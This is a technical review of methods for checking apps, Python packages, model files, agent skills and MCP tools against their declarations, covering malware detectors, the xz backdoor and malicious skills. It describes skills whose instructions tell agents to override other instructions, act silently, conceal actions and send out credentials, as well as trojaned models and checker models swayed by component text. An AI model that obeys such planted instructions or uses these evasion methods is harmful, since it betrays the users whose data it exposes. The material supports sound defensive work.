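*PrivacyAssist* (Nguyen, Di Tullio and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to compare the permissions users had granted each app with the app's Data Safety entries and description. It found only 16% of 2,347 apps fully consistent. However, it also counted an app as inconsistent if the app declared a type of data without holding a matching permission. Facebook fails by this rule because it declares that it collects messages and financial information, which users can simply type into the app. Leaving out the apps whose only mismatch was of this kind, about 60% held a permission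 with no matching entry, though this doesn't prove that the data left the phone.

Nguyen and colleagues had students check 100 of the apps by hand. The model's results were right for 90 apps and false alarms for the other ten, often because the app had several purposes, as LinkedIn does. The students found no inconsistency that the model had missed. When the model was not given definitions of Android's permissions and Google's data types, about 35% of its results were false positives. The check shows that the model applied the researchers' definition of an inconsistency well, but it does not show whether apps that meet this definition are misleading.

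Running the app gives stronger evidence. In *SCOPE*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied the explanations that apps show when they ask for a permission. They used 600 apps from the Chinese market by hand for at least five minutes each, and logged every sensitive call together with the part of the app that made it. Of 1,031 permission requests, 15% came with no explanation. Of the 873 explanations, 28% were incomplete, mostly because they left out third-party software development kits (SDKs), ready-made code that developers build into their apps. One navigation app asked for the user's location to plan routes and find nearby vehicles, a reason WHYPER would presumably have accepted, but an advertising SDK inside the app was also reading the location.

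A reviewer can record network traffic for evidence that data leaves the device. Xiong, Simhadri and colleagues (2026), in *AVP-Inspect*, did this for 324 apps on Apple's Vision Pro headset. Software can't control the headset during testing, so they mounted it on a dummy head, steered its cursor with an imitation Bluetooth mouse and pressed its buttons with small motors. Each app ran for 20 minutes while a computer intercepted its traffic. A program then matched the names and values in the traffic to types of data, and compared these with the app's privacy label, its privacy policy and, if it had one, its privacy manifest, a machine-readable file that declares data collection.

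Of the 247 apps that sent any traffic, 188 had at least one violation, and 61.1% of privacy-related data flows lacked proper disclosure. The researchers counted 1,785 violations of privacy labels. In 1,127 of them, the developer had left out a type of data, and in the other 658, the developer had declared that the app did not collect data that it sent. Most of the undisclosed traffic came from SDKs.

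To test the method, Xiong and colleagues explored another 50 apps by hand and found 157 violations, of which the automatic system caught 151. This shows that the system explores apps thoroughly enough. It is weaker evidence that each violation is real, because the manual and automatic runs used the same rules for matching traffic to types of data.

Some developers objected to those rules. The researchers contacted the developers of 119 apps and received ten replies. Two agreed to correct or refine their disclosures, while four disputed how the researchers had classified the data or what the traffic showed. One argued that a token recording which advertisement led to an installation isn't a device identifier. Apple reproduced the findings. Four developers had relied on what the SDK's maker told them about its data, so many of the gaps probably come from developers who don't know what their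 own apps send, although the user's data goes to the third party either way.

### What skills and models would need

A reviewer could search an agent skill's description for an explanation of each capability, but would first have to extract a list of capabilities from the skill's scripts and instructions. A language model can also compare the instructions with the description directly, as *On the (In)Security of LLM App Stores* (2024) does when it scores how well a chatbot app's instructions match its description. With either method, the length limit on skill descriptions leaves publishers little room to explain everything a skill does.

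Peer comparison needs many skills with similar purposes, a common list of behaviours and some confidence that most of the skills behave as declared. Public registries already hold enough skills, but that confidence is harder to get because most of the skills Wu and colleagues surveyed didn't match their declarations. A classifier trained on that collection would learn to treat many of the mismatches as normal. A smaller set that people had reviewed would be a better starting point.

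Before a reviewer could repeat the tests of privacy labels on skills, publishers would have to declare what data a skill collects and where it goes, which the Agent Skills specification doesn't require. The reviewer would then have to separate traffic the skill causes from traffic the agent would send anyway.

These methods work less well for trained models. A model has no list of permissions for its model card to explain, and weights can't open a network connection by themselves, so recording traffic tests the program that runs the model. Peer comparison is more promising. A reviewer could give the same inputs to several models with the same declared purpose and look for one that answers differently. But a trojaned model can answer like its peers until an input contains its trigger. Even then, if all the peers derive from one base model that contains the backdoor, they may all respond to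 the trigger in the same way, and none would stand out.

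## Looking for code the publisher did not mention

Packages declare so little that a reviewer has almost nothing to compare the code with. The reviewer can instead look for code that resembles known malware, check that the package matches its publisher's public source code, or list everything the package could do and ask whether its purpose explains those capabilities.

Popular packages need checking too, because attackers sometimes add code to them. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (Ryan, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of litellm, a Python package downloaded three million times in one day. In March 2026, attackers uploaded malicious code to it that collected users' cloud credentials.

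### Signatures, rules and classifiers

A signature identifies one known malicious file, usually by its hash, a short string computed from the file's contents. A scanner hashes every file in a package and looks for each hash on a blocklist. A match is almost certainly right, but changing a single character in a file changes its hash, so this method finds only exact copies.

A scanner can instead use rules to flag lines that contain suspicious operations. PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, introduced a check of this kind in 2020. It used four rules to search `setup.py`, a script that can run when someone installs a package, for operations such as network connections and commands that start other programs.

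A rule that detects an operation can't determine its purpose. *LastPyMile* (Vu, Massacci and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of `b64decode`, a function that decodes text. One malicious package used it to conceal a server's address, while the popular package urllib3 uses it to read security certificates, so a rule that searches for `b64decode` flags both.

Vu, Newman and Meyers (2022), in *A Benchmark Comparison of Python Malware Detection Approaches*, measured how often this happens. They ran PyPI's rules on 168 malicious packages, 1,430 popular ones and 986 chosen at random, and counted the packages with at least one alert:

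| Files scanned | Malicious | Popular | Random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `setup.py` only | 58.9% | 33.2% | 14.9% |
| All Python files | 85.7% | 94.2% | 67.8% |

When the rules covered all files, they flagged popular packages more often than malicious ones, probably because popular packages contain far more code. Another rule-based tool raised 124,267 alerts on one popular package.

PyPI's administrators told the researchers that they could spend about 20 minutes a week on malware reports, at roughly a minute per alert. The registry was receiving 20,000 releases a week, so even a false-positive rate of 14.9% would mean about 3,000 false alarms, or 50 hours of work. The administrators switched the check off after two years and relied instead on outside researchers, who scan the registry, sort through the false alarms themselves and report what they find.

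A classifier combines many weak signs of malicious code into one score. In *One Detector Fits All*, Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025) count how often a package calls each of 215 sensitive functions and check whether it runs code during installation. They also measure how random its text looks, since encoded text looks more random than ordinary text, and look for suspicious sequences, such as code that reads details about the computer and then uses the network. Training on about 3,200 malicious and 3,400 benign packages set the weight of each sign. The user chooses the score above which the classifier flags a package.

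With its threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate, the classifier caught 95% of the malicious packages in the test set, while GuardDog, a rule-based tool, caught less than 7%. The classifier's recall fell to about 69% on packages uploaded to PyPI in late 2024, because its training data dated from 2023 and did not represent newer uploads well. Adding the late-2024 packages to the training data raised recall on uploads from spring 2025 from 71% to 83%.

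### Results across a whole registry

Montaruli and colleagues then ran the retrained classifier on 91,949 releases, covering 37 days of PyPI uploads in spring 2025. They knew of 216 malicious releases among them.

| False-positive rate allowed | Malicious releases caught | False alarms | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 208 | 27,478 | 0.8% |
| 10% | 196 | 9,152 | 2.1% |
| 1% | 180 | 781 | 18.7% |
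| 0.1% | 92 | 81 | 53.2% |
| 0.05% | 77 | 35 | 68.8% |

At the 0.1% setting, the administrators would see about two false alarms a day, which fits their 20 minutes a week, but they would miss 124 of the 216 malicious releases. A company can use a looser setting because it checks far fewer packages. In a test with a software company that used 584 Python packages, the company would have had 46 false alarms in the same 37 days at the 10% setting. Nobody attacked those packages during that time, so the test could not measure recall.

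The recall figures for PyPI are probably too high. The 216 releases came from public malware databases and from the researchers' review of what their detectors flagged, so any malicious release that nobody noticed counts as benign.

The malicious code was in `setup.py` in only 35 of the 92 releases caught at the 0.1% setting. PyPI's original check would not have read the code in the other 57.

*MalGuard* (2025) reports better precision for another detector, which flagged 144 of 64,348 packages uploaded over about five weeks. Human reviewers confirmed that 113 of these (78%) were malicious. Of the 31 false alarms, 25 were test demos and six were pranks, including a package that displays the words "Crazy Thursday". The reviewers looked only at flagged packages, so recall is unknown.

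There is much less evidence for npm, the main JavaScript registry. Montaruli and colleagues cite a ten-day trial by Ladisa and colleagues on npm and PyPI that had a precision of 4.4%, or about 22 false alarms for every malicious package found.

### Asking a language model

A language model can read a package's code, judge whether it is malicious, and explain why. Ryan and colleagues tested 13 models on single files from 10 malicious and 93 benign Python packages, using five styles of prompt and up to three randomness settings. The models usually caught the malicious files, with recall below 50% in only 1.6% of configurations. But they also flagged so many benign files that precision was below 50% in 51% of configurations.

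Average F1 ranged from 0.40 for the weakest model to 0.99 for GPT-4.1. Qwen-3 Coder's score went from 0 to 1 on the same style of prompt when only the randomness setting changed, so a model's score means little unless the reviewer uses the same configuration.

Ten malicious files are also too few to show that a detector is ready for a registry. A model that caught all ten could plausibly still miss a quarter of malicious files in general. A model that raised no false alarms on 93 benign files could still have a false-positive rate of 3%, or about 600 false alarms in a week of 20,000 releases. The test was easier than real work in one respect, since no benign package had more than 260 lines and the researchers found longer malicious packages harder for the models to analyse. But GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, so the best current models may do better.

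In a second test, the researchers asked the models which of 47 signs of malice each of 370 malicious packages contained. On average, the models found 41% of the signs that were present, and 70% of the signs they named were really there. They found 71% of the shell commands but only 12% of the decoys, features that make a malicious package look useful. To recognise a decoy, a model has to judge what the author intended. Ryan and colleagues recommend using language models to choose packages for human review, but not relying on them to explain what a malicious package does.

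### Comparing the package with its source

Open-source publishers usually keep their code in a public repository and upload a separate package to a registry. Reviewers tend to read the repository, while users install the package. An attacker who can alter only the package can therefore add code that reviewers are unlikely to see. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) describes two early cases, in 2010 and 2011, in which attackers broke into the servers that distributed the file-transfer programs ProFTPD and vsFTPd and offered backdoored releases for several days.

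LastPyMile, the tool that Vu, Massacci and colleagues built, finds such additions in Python packages:

1. It goes through every saved version in the repository, on every branch, and records each file's hash and each line of text.
2. It does the same for the files in the package.
3. It reports any file whose hash never appears in the repository, and any line in that file that never appears there either.

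Searching the whole history means that the reviewer doesn't have to work out which saved version corresponds to the package.

The researchers compared 93,252 package files, from 2,438 popular projects, with their repositories. They found that 65% differed, but only 5.8% differed in their Python code. Many of the differences were harmless, such as version numbers and other details added by packaging tools. A difference is therefore weak evidence of an attack, but reviewers can use it to decide where to look.

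LastPyMile works best together with a scanner. The researchers took three genuine packages and three malicious ones with similar names, and counted the alerts from Bandit, a rule-based scanner:

| Package | Type | Alerts in whole package | Alerts in added lines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| urllib3 | Genuine | 1,398 | 0 |
| requests | Genuine | 505 | 0 |
| setuptools | Genuine | 762 | 0 |
| urlib3 | Malicious | 1,044 | 12 |
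| request | Malicious | 27 | 20 |
| setup-tools | Malicious | 489 | 12 |

Scanning only the added lines removed every false alarm on the genuine packages and left few enough alerts on the others for someone to read. But six packages are a small sample, and the researchers had written extra Bandit rules to catch this kind of attack. LastPyMile also can't flag malicious code that is already in the repository.

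When a package contains compiled code, the reviewer can't compare it with the source line by line and has to build it again. Reproducible Builds' *Definitions* calls a build reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate bit-for-bit identical copies. This is hard because build tools often insert details such as the time of the build.

Google's OSS Rebuild tolerates some of these differences. Suozzo (2025) explains in *Introducing OSS Rebuild* that it works out how to build a published package, rebuilds it, and compares the two versions after removing differences such as how the files were compressed. Google publishes a statement that others can verify if the versions match, but not if the package contains code that is missing from the public repository. A missing statement isn't proof of tampering, since the automation can't reproduce every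 package. The project started with packages from PyPI, npm and the Rust registry, and has since added Ruby and Debian packages.

### The xz Utils backdoor

xz Utils is a set of compression tools that Linux distributions use widely. In March 2024, Andres Freund, a developer of the Postgres database, discovered a backdoor in versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1. It interfered with SSH, a common way of logging in to a server remotely. According to Malka (2025), in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, a maintainer using the name Jia Tan had inserted it over three years.

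Freund found the xz backdoor by accident. His report, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), describes SSH logins on a pre-release version of Debian that used too much processor time, with a failed login taking 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. Valgrind, a tool for finding memory errors, was also reporting problems. He traced the trouble to liblzma, the xz compression library. The SSH server doesn't use liblzma directly, but Debian and several other distributions modify the server in a way that loads it. Freund first suspected Debian's package, then found the backdoor in the xz project's own releases.

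The attacker had split the backdoor between the repository and the release archives, the bundles of source code that distributions download. The repository held most of the malicious code, disguised as compressed test files. The release archives also had a line in a build script that was not in the repository. During a build, that line started a process that extracted the code from the test files and added it to liblzma.

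Comparing the archive with the repository would have revealed the extra line. LastPyMile would have missed it, though, because it compares lines only in Python files. No such comparison would have flagged the test files, because they were also in the repository. A reviewer might still have asked what they were for, since Freund found that no test in version 5.6.0 used them.

Reproducing the build isn't enough either, because Reproducible Builds accepts a release archive as source code. Anyone who built xz from the compromised archive could get the same backdoored library every time. *How NixOS could have detected the XZ supply-chain attack* (2025) therefore proposes rebuilding the package from an independently obtained archive and checking that the results match. GitHub generates such archives directly from the repository, and they lacked the extra line. The build conditions matter too, because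 the malicious script acted only when someone was building a Debian or RPM package, the two main formats for Linux software.

A reviewer could also watch the build. *Build Code is Still Code* (2026) points out that compiling a program shouldn't involve its test files, and shows that a build system that separates the two would have kept the backdoor out of liblzma.

Language models can help with compiled code. In *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025), researchers had GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 mini summarise the differences between a clean liblzma and the backdoored one, and judge the summaries. GPT-5 recognised the backdoor from either model's summaries, but GPT-5 mini missed it when judging its own. This was only one attack, and it was already famous, so the models may have recognised it from their training data.

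### Listing what a package can reach

Even when a package matches its source, the user may not know what it can do, especially if it relies on dozens of other packages. Google (2023) introduced Capslock to show what Go packages can do. Capslock follows the calls made by a package's functions, including calls into other packages, until it reaches a sensitive operation in Go's standard library. It reports each type of operation as a capability, such as using the network or running another program, and gives an example of a call path that leads to it.

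In an example in Google's documentation, Capslock analyses its own code and reports one way it could run another program. The call is indirect, through a library that Capslock uses to load Go code. That library may start a separate program to do the loading. Google finds this unsurprising given what Capslock is for.

The capability list resembles N in the permission comparison, and a reviewer still needs something to compare it with. For a hypothetical package that formats dates, the reviewer could write down in advance that it needs the system clock and perhaps some files. If Capslock then reports network access, the reviewer can follow the path to find out why. Google planned to let publishers set the capabilities their packages require, which would give users a real declaration to check. Until publishers do that, the list a reviewer has approved can serve as the declaration for the next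 version, and git-pkgs offers a tool that stops a build when the list changes.

Like Stowaway, Capslock can count code that never runs, and it can't distinguish proper use of a capability from misuse.

Google publishes Capslock results for Go packages on its site deps.dev, so users don't have to run the tool. According to the Capslock Project's *Know what your dependencies can do*, versions for Rust and Java also exist but are less mature. Python and JavaScript would be harder to cover, because programs in these languages often decide at run time which functions to call, as Android apps do through reflection.

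### Model files that run code

Some model files can run code as soon as someone loads them. Pickle, a Python format for saving objects, is the main example. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and these can include calls to Python functions. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) shows a model file that begins with a command to delete the user's files. The command runs when a developer loads the model, before it has processed any input.

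Pickle remains common. *DITTO* (2026) surveyed 10,023 popular repositories, all less than a year old, on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and found thousands of pickle-based models. Scanners like PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, read a pickle file's instructions without running them and report risky operations. They have the same problem as the `b64decode` rule, because legitimate models also call functions when they load. DITTO therefore simulates loading and records what each instruction would do, without carrying out the sensitive operations.

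A scanner can also fail to read a file or lack support for its format. *Beyond F1* (2026) therefore measures how many files each scanner covers and how often it finishes, as well as whether its verdicts are right. A reviewer should treat a file without a verdict as unchecked, not as clean.

Restricting what a file can do avoids some of the guesswork. The machine-learning library PyTorch has a `weights_only` setting that limits what a pickle file can load. *PickleBall* (2025) presents a tool that enforces a policy on pickle files during loading. Safetensors files contain no instructions to execute, only the model's numbers and a header that gives each array's name, number type, shape and position. The loader checks that the header is valid and fits the data. If the model comes with Python scripts, however, the reviewer has to check those as a package.

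None of these checks examines what the model has learned. Someone who trains a backdoor into a model changes the values of its weights, and the new values fit the same header and arrays as the old ones. A safetensors file containing a trojaned model is therefore still valid. If its hash matches the publisher's, nobody changed the file after it was published, but the publisher may have uploaded a trojaned model. Rebuilding the model from source would mean repeating the training with the same data and settings, which few reviewers could do even if the publisher released everything they needed.

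### Scripts and instructions in skills

The scripts in an agent skill are ordinary code, so a reviewer can use signatures, rules, classifiers and capability lists on them. But the error rates measured on packages may not hold for skills. A skill has no `setup.py`, and many legitimate skills exist to run commands or fetch web pages, so signs of malware in a package may mean little in a skill.

A skill's instructions are harder to check. A hash identifies only exact copies of a malicious instruction, so rewording the instruction avoids a match. The text also contains no function calls for a tool like Capslock to follow. If a skill tells the agent to "keep a backup of the conversation online", the agent uses its own network access, and the skill's scripts may contain no network code.

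Comparing a skill with its source does work on prose, because it only requires finding lines that differ. If a registry's copy of a skill contains a sentence that is missing from the author's repository, the reviewer can find that sentence without knowing what it would make an agent do. But if the author put the sentence in the repository, the two copies match, and someone has to read the sentence and decide whether the skill's description covers it.

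## Comparing an agent skill or tool with its description

Several research groups have built checkers that use language models to compare the behaviour of a skill or MCP server with its description. A language model can read both prose and code, which makes it useful for components that rely on both. But it can miss mismatches or report ones that aren't there, and the component's text can influence the model's answer. The checkers differ mainly in how much of the comparison they leave to the model.

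### Reducing a skill to two lists

In Behavioral Integrity Verification (BIV), the method that Wu and colleagues developed for skills, a language model helps to collect the evidence but doesn't make the comparison. BIV draws the declared set D and the actual set A from the same list of 29 capabilities, so an ordinary program can subtract one from the other. The capabilities fall into seven categories:

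| Category | Capabilities |
| --- | --- |
| Network (4) | Send a web request, open another outgoing connection, accept incoming connections, download and run code |
| Files (7) | Read project files, sensitive files or the home folder; write ordinary or sensitive files; list files; delete files |
| Running programs (4) | Start a program, start one through a shell, run text as code, run code assembled at run time |
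| Environment (3) | Read particular environment variables, all of them, or sensitive ones |
| Encoding (3) | Base64 encoding, encryption, compression |
| Credentials (3) | Read, create or transmit passwords and keys |
| Instructions (5) | Override the agent's other instructions, conceal something, change the agent's identity, act silently, tell the agent to send data out |

BIV fills in D and A separately:

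1. For D, a parser reads the structured fields in the metadata and a language model reads the prose. D contains every capability that either of them finds.
2. For A, code analysers search the scripts and a language model reads the instructions. Again, a capability counts if either finds it.
3. A filter discards any capability that the model reports without a matching quotation from the skill. This removed 5.7% of the model's claims.
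4. The code analysers trace data from where a script reads it, through any conversion, to where the script sends or uses it.
5. The analysers flag four combinations: reading, encoding and sending data; downloading, saving and running a file; decoding text and running it as code; and moving file contents elsewhere without declaring it.

D depends heavily on how the model reads prose because the skill format has no field for capabilities. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) cites four proposals to add such fields to the standard, for things like credentials and required permissions.

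BIV can follow data from one function to another in Python, but in JavaScript and shell scripts it searches for text patterns and reports a flow only if its start and end are in the same file. It therefore undercounts flows in those languages.

### A worked example

An invented skill called meeting-notes is described as a way to summarise the meeting transcripts in a project folder, save the summaries and compress old ones. Under its instructions, the agent reads each transcript, writes a summary and then runs `backup.py` without mentioning it. Nothing in the skill compresses files, and the script copies all the environment variables, which often include passwords and access keys, encodes them in Base64 and sends them to a web address.

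- D = {read project files, write files, compress data}
- A = {read project files, write files, start a program, read all environment variables, encode in Base64, send a web request, act silently}
- A − D = {start a program, read all environment variables, encode in Base64, send a web request, act silently}
- D − A = {compress data}

Some of these six differences matter more than others. The missing compression is a declared feature that the skill lacks, and starting a program is normal for a skill with a script. The data flow is much more worrying, because the skill encodes all the environment variables in Base64 and passes them to a web request. BIV uses this combination to detect data theft.

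To turn this evidence into a verdict, Wu and colleagues use a second language model call, the judge, and a fixed rule. The judge reads the evidence together with the skill and labels the skill safe or malicious. The rule sets a risk level from the evidence alone. The risk is critical if, for example, the code encodes data and then sends it, or sends the environment variables in bulk. The final verdict is:

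malicious if (risk is high or critical) or (the judge's label is malicious)

The judge can therefore add an alarm but can't cancel one that the rule has raised. Even if the judge accepted `backup.py` as a harmless backup, BIV would still report meeting-notes as malicious.

Wu and colleagues found a real skill that is described as a tool for creating and editing presentations and declares only file access in its metadata. One line in a 38 KB JavaScript file decodes a Base64 string and runs it as code. Every 30 seconds, that code opens a connection that gives an outsider control of the machine. Two judge models labelled the skill safe, one on the grounds that the decoding and code evaluation were necessary for its core functionality. A rule overrode them because the code ran a decoded string and the skill had declared neither decoding nor code evaluation.

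The rule can also be wrong about a legitimate skill. If `backup.py` sent the settings to a server the user owned, BIV would produce the same evidence because it doesn't record the destination, so someone would have to look up the address to tell the difference.

### What BIV found in a registry

Wu and colleagues ran BIV on 49,943 skills from the OpenClaw registry and found 250,706 deviations, meaning capabilities that were in only one of the two sets. They report that 80.0% of skills had at least one deviation, counting each distinct skill name once and including only deviations that fitted into one of their analysis groups. The figure rises to 91.0% when every skill is counted separately and all deviations are included.

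A deviation can be minor. Without `backup.py` and the instruction to run it, meeting-notes would still count among the 80% because of the missing compression. About 29% of the deviations were unfulfilled declarations in skills that contain no code, where a parser has nothing to check.

The researchers also sorted 163,754 deviations by likely intent. They attributed 81.1% to developer oversight and 18.9% to adversarial intent. They used fifteen rules to label slightly under half of the grouped deviations and a language model to label the rest. The 81.1% includes about 8,000 cases that the classifier marked as ambiguous.

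The 81.1% figure partly reflects the labelling rules. One rule treats an unfulfilled declaration as innocent unless an earlier rule applies, and unfulfilled declarations make up about 40% of the grouped deviations. If nearly all the adversarial labels belong to undeclared behaviours, as the researchers' description suggests, about 31% of those behaviours were labelled adversarial. Another rule labels every instruction-level capability adversarial, which helps explain why 96% of the deviations in that category have that label.

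Two human annotators examined 150 deviations and judged whether the recorded evidence showed that the skill had the capability. Both reached a definite answer on 122, and the evidence supported between 88% and 98% of those. Two language models from other companies checked a different sample and rated only 61% of the capability claims as supported on average, often disagreeing with each other. Nobody checked the intent labels, so the 81.1% is a classifier's estimate of unknown accuracy.

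### How many malicious skills BIV catches

Wu and colleagues tested BIV on 906 skills, of which 404 were malicious. They compared it with asking the same language model, Claude Opus 4.6, to audit each skill in a single request.

| Source of malicious skills | Number | Recall of BIV | Recall of the model alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real malware | 44 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Skill-Inject, generated attacks | 160 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
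| SkillJect, generated attacks | 200 | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| All | 404 | 0.93 | 0.69 |

BIV's F1 over the whole test was 0.949, with 11 false alarms on 502 benign skills. But the researchers generated 360 of the 404 malicious skills themselves, using published methods. On the 44 real malicious skills and the benign skills from the same source, F1 was only 0.68, because BIV missed 16 of the 44 and raised 10 false alarms. With so few samples, its true recall on malware of this kind could plausibly be from 49% to 76%.

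BIV caught twice as much real malware as the model alone, so collecting evidence first seems to help. The choice of judge may matter too. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, BIV caught 38 of the 44. The researchers recommend that version when missing an attack is worse than doing an extra review.

### Asking opposite questions about MCP tools

DCIChecker, which Shi and colleagues built for MCP servers, leaves the comparison itself to a language model. The model reads a tool's description and code and looks for seven kinds of inconsistency. The researchers illustrate them with a file-search tool:

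| Kind | What the description offers | What the code does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Undeclared function | Search local files | Searches cloud storage as well |
| Overclaimed function | Search local and cloud files | Searches only local files |
| Misclaimed function | Search local files | Deletes the named file |
| Ambiguous function | Process local files | Searches local files |
| Excessive resource use | Search local files | Indexes the whole disk first |
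| Undeclared change | Search local files | Opens the folder's permissions to every user |
| Data leak | Search local files | Also uploads the search query |

One server can offer many tools, so the checker first identifies which code belongs to each. It recognises four ways in which Python developers register a tool, and uses the registration to find the function that runs when an agent calls the tool. It then follows calls to other functions in the same project, up to three levels deep, and collects their code, but it does not follow calls into common libraries. At the third level, only 4.7% of the further calls led to more of the project's own code, so a deeper search would add little for most tools.

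DCIChecker also lists sensitive calls, such as network requests, and keeps any fixed values in them, so the model receives any web address written in the code. BIV's data flows lack this information about destinations.

The model's answer depends heavily on how the question is worded. Shi and colleagues attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with what a prompt suggests. On their 400 hand-labelled description-code pairs, the direct prompt, which asked only whether the description and code were consistent, had a recall of 47.21%. A reverse prompt, which asked whether they were inconsistent, flagged all 197 inconsistent pairs but also 53 consistent ones, for a precision of 78.80%.

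DCIChecker therefore asks both questions. If the answers match, including the kind of inconsistency, it accepts them. Otherwise, it uses a third prompt to give the model both sets of reasons and ask it to decide. This prompt tells the model to examine the code and description before considering the reasons, and to disregard trivial complaints. DCIChecker needed the third prompt for 153 of the 400 pairs. With all three prompts, it achieved 96% precision and 97.5% recall on this sample.

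The same sample favours DCIChecker over its competitors. DCIChecker found 192 of the 197 inconsistent pairs, while the closest competitor, a reimplementation of a method called MCPDiff, found 90. But those 192 pairs were in the sample because DCIChecker had flagged them, and the sample left out most of the inconsistencies that only the other tools could find. A fairer comparison used 280 inconsistencies that the researchers created by altering consistent pairs. DCIChecker's final results included 263 of them, and MCPDiff's included 112. DCIChecker did worst on ambiguous descriptions, finding 26 of 40.

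Across 2,214 Python servers, DCIChecker found 1,907 inconsistent tools, or 9.93% of the 19,200 it extracted (11.20% if tools without a description are excluded). Of the servers, 775 (35%) had at least one inconsistent tool. Overclaiming was the most common problem, at 35% of cases. For example, one tool is described as running database queries "safely", but its code runs any query it receives without checking it.

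### Leaving some questions open

A checker that must answer yes or no has to guess when the evidence is incomplete. *SkillConsist* (Meng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker for skills that can leave a comparison undecided.

SkillConsist first separates a skill's declarations from its implementation. It treats an instruction such as "run the synchronisation script and upload its result" as implementation, even though it is prose, and a command example that shows an available option as a declaration. A language model turns each statement into a record of its condition, affected object, effect and location in the files, and program analysis adds records from the code. The checker then links related records on each side, because one short declaration may correspond to several implementation steps.

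When SkillConsist finds a matching promise and implementation, the comparison has three main outcomes:

- Supported: the evidence shows that the implementation does what the declaration requires.
- Contradicted: the evidence shows a conflict.
- Unknown: the evidence is insufficient to decide.

A fourth label, not applicable, covers declarations that don't require the skill to do anything. If a skill's documentation gives JSON as the default export format but the code sets the default to CSV and uses it, the declaration is labelled contradicted. If the checker can't determine which default takes effect, the label is unknown.

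Claims that something is missing need more evidence, since failing to find a feature doesn't prove it isn't there. SkillConsist reports a missing counterpart only after listing every place where one could be and checking them all. When Meng and colleagues removed this requirement, reported inconsistencies rose from 858 to 5,792, and false reports from 278 to 5,039.

The researchers tested SkillConsist on 633 skills: the 500 most downloaded on ClawHub, OpenClaw's registry, and 133 from Skill-Inject. Human reviewers had found 319 of the 633 skills inconsistent. SkillConsist had a precision of 86.9%, a recall of 89.0% and an F1 of 87.9%. The best of four other methods had an F1 of 67.5%, hardly better than the 67.0% that flagging every skill would give, since about half were inconsistent. The researchers could not include BIV or DCIChecker in the comparison because neither had public code.

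SkillConsist is less reliable at locating specific inconsistencies. It found 257 of the 442 that reviewers had marked, and about a third of its reports were wrong. A reviewer can use it to choose which skills to examine, but will still have to check each report and look for inconsistencies it missed. The tests also counted a skill with only unknown results as consistent. A reviewer should treat such a skill as unchecked, like a model file that a scanner can't read.

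### Why the estimates range from 10% to 91%

The studies count different things:

| Study | Unit | What counts as a gap | Share with a gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wu and colleagues | Skill | Any difference in 29 capabilities | 80.0% or 91.0% |
| Meng and colleagues | Popular ClawHub skill | A conflict, a missing feature or an undeclared behaviour, confirmed by people | 51.8% |
| Shi and colleagues | MCP server | At least one inconsistent tool | 35.0% |
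| Shi and colleagues | MCP tool | A mismatched function or an undeclared side effect | 9.93% |

A skill is a whole package, so it is more like an MCP server, which offers about nine tools on average, than a single tool. Any of a server's tools can have a gap, so skills are better compared with the 35% figure for servers than the 9.93% figure for tools. If gaps were spread at random and every server had the average number of tools, about 60% of servers would have at least one. The actual share is lower because gaps are concentrated in a few servers, with 8% of servers accounting for 60% of the inconsistent tools.

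The definitions explain much of the remaining difference. Suppose a component converts spreadsheets to PDF by starting an office program, but its description mentions only the conversion. BIV would probably count "start a program" as undeclared. DCIChecker would probably pass the component because its final prompt tells the model to ignore implementation details that don't change the meaning.

The ClawHub study suggests that many of BIV's deviations are details of this sort. Undeclared behaviour accounts for 54% of BIV's deviations but only 9% (41 of 442) of the inconsistencies that Meng and colleagues' reviewers marked. The two studies used different skills and divided behaviour differently, which may explain part of the gap.

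All these figures describe gaps between text and behaviour, and most gaps are not attacks. *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks* (2026) analyses 1,182 manually confirmed inconsistencies in 575 skills and separately tests whether such gaps affect what happens when an agent runs the skill.

### What confirmed malicious skills contain

*Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which narrowed 98,380 skills to 157 malicious ones, gives a better picture of real attacks. Its static screening searched the scripts and instructions for 14 suspicious patterns and used a language model to find malicious instructions that fixed patterns would miss.

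The researchers found 632 instances of attack techniques in the 157 skills, an average of four per skill. The most common was downloading and running outside code, followed by manipulating the agent's behaviour and collecting credentials. About 84.2% of the instances were in SKILL.md, the file that holds the skill's description and instructions, and only 8.5% were in scripts. A scanner built for packages, which reads only code, would miss most of them.

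Comparing a skill with its description would help with many of these skills, but not all. Two researchers judged that 115 of the 157 skills (73.2%) had a feature that users could not have inferred from the public documentation. The most common such feature was a connection to an undocumented network address. The researchers did not agree on any such feature in the other 42, so a reviewer who looked only for undeclared behaviour might have found nothing to report.

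The figures may not represent malicious skills in general, because a single attacker, who imitated well-known brands using a template, produced 54.1% of the 157 skills. Some of the 157 may also not be malicious. Wu and colleagues could retrieve only 56 of them when collecting real malware for their test, and they removed 12 of those because neither running nor reading them revealed anything malicious, though some may have changed since the original study. The registries removed all 157 after Liu and colleagues reported them, which supports the findings, although a registry might also remove a reported skill as a precaution.

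The 157 skills confirmed as malicious are a minimum. Liu and colleagues reviewed 413 of the 4,130 suspicious skills they had not confirmed as malicious and found that 1.9% were attacks they had missed. At that rate, the 4,130 would include about 80 missed attacks. Most of the others contained triggers that did not activate within the 60-second test, so the true number could be higher.

Confirmed attacks make up only 0.16% of the 98,380 skills. Wu and colleagues' classifier labelled 8.8% of OpenClaw skills malicious, a share more than 50 times as high. The two figures come from different registries and rest on different evidence. The 0.16% includes only skills that two people confirmed as malicious after test runs, while the 8.8% comes from automatic labels that nobody has checked.

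### When the component's text sways the checker

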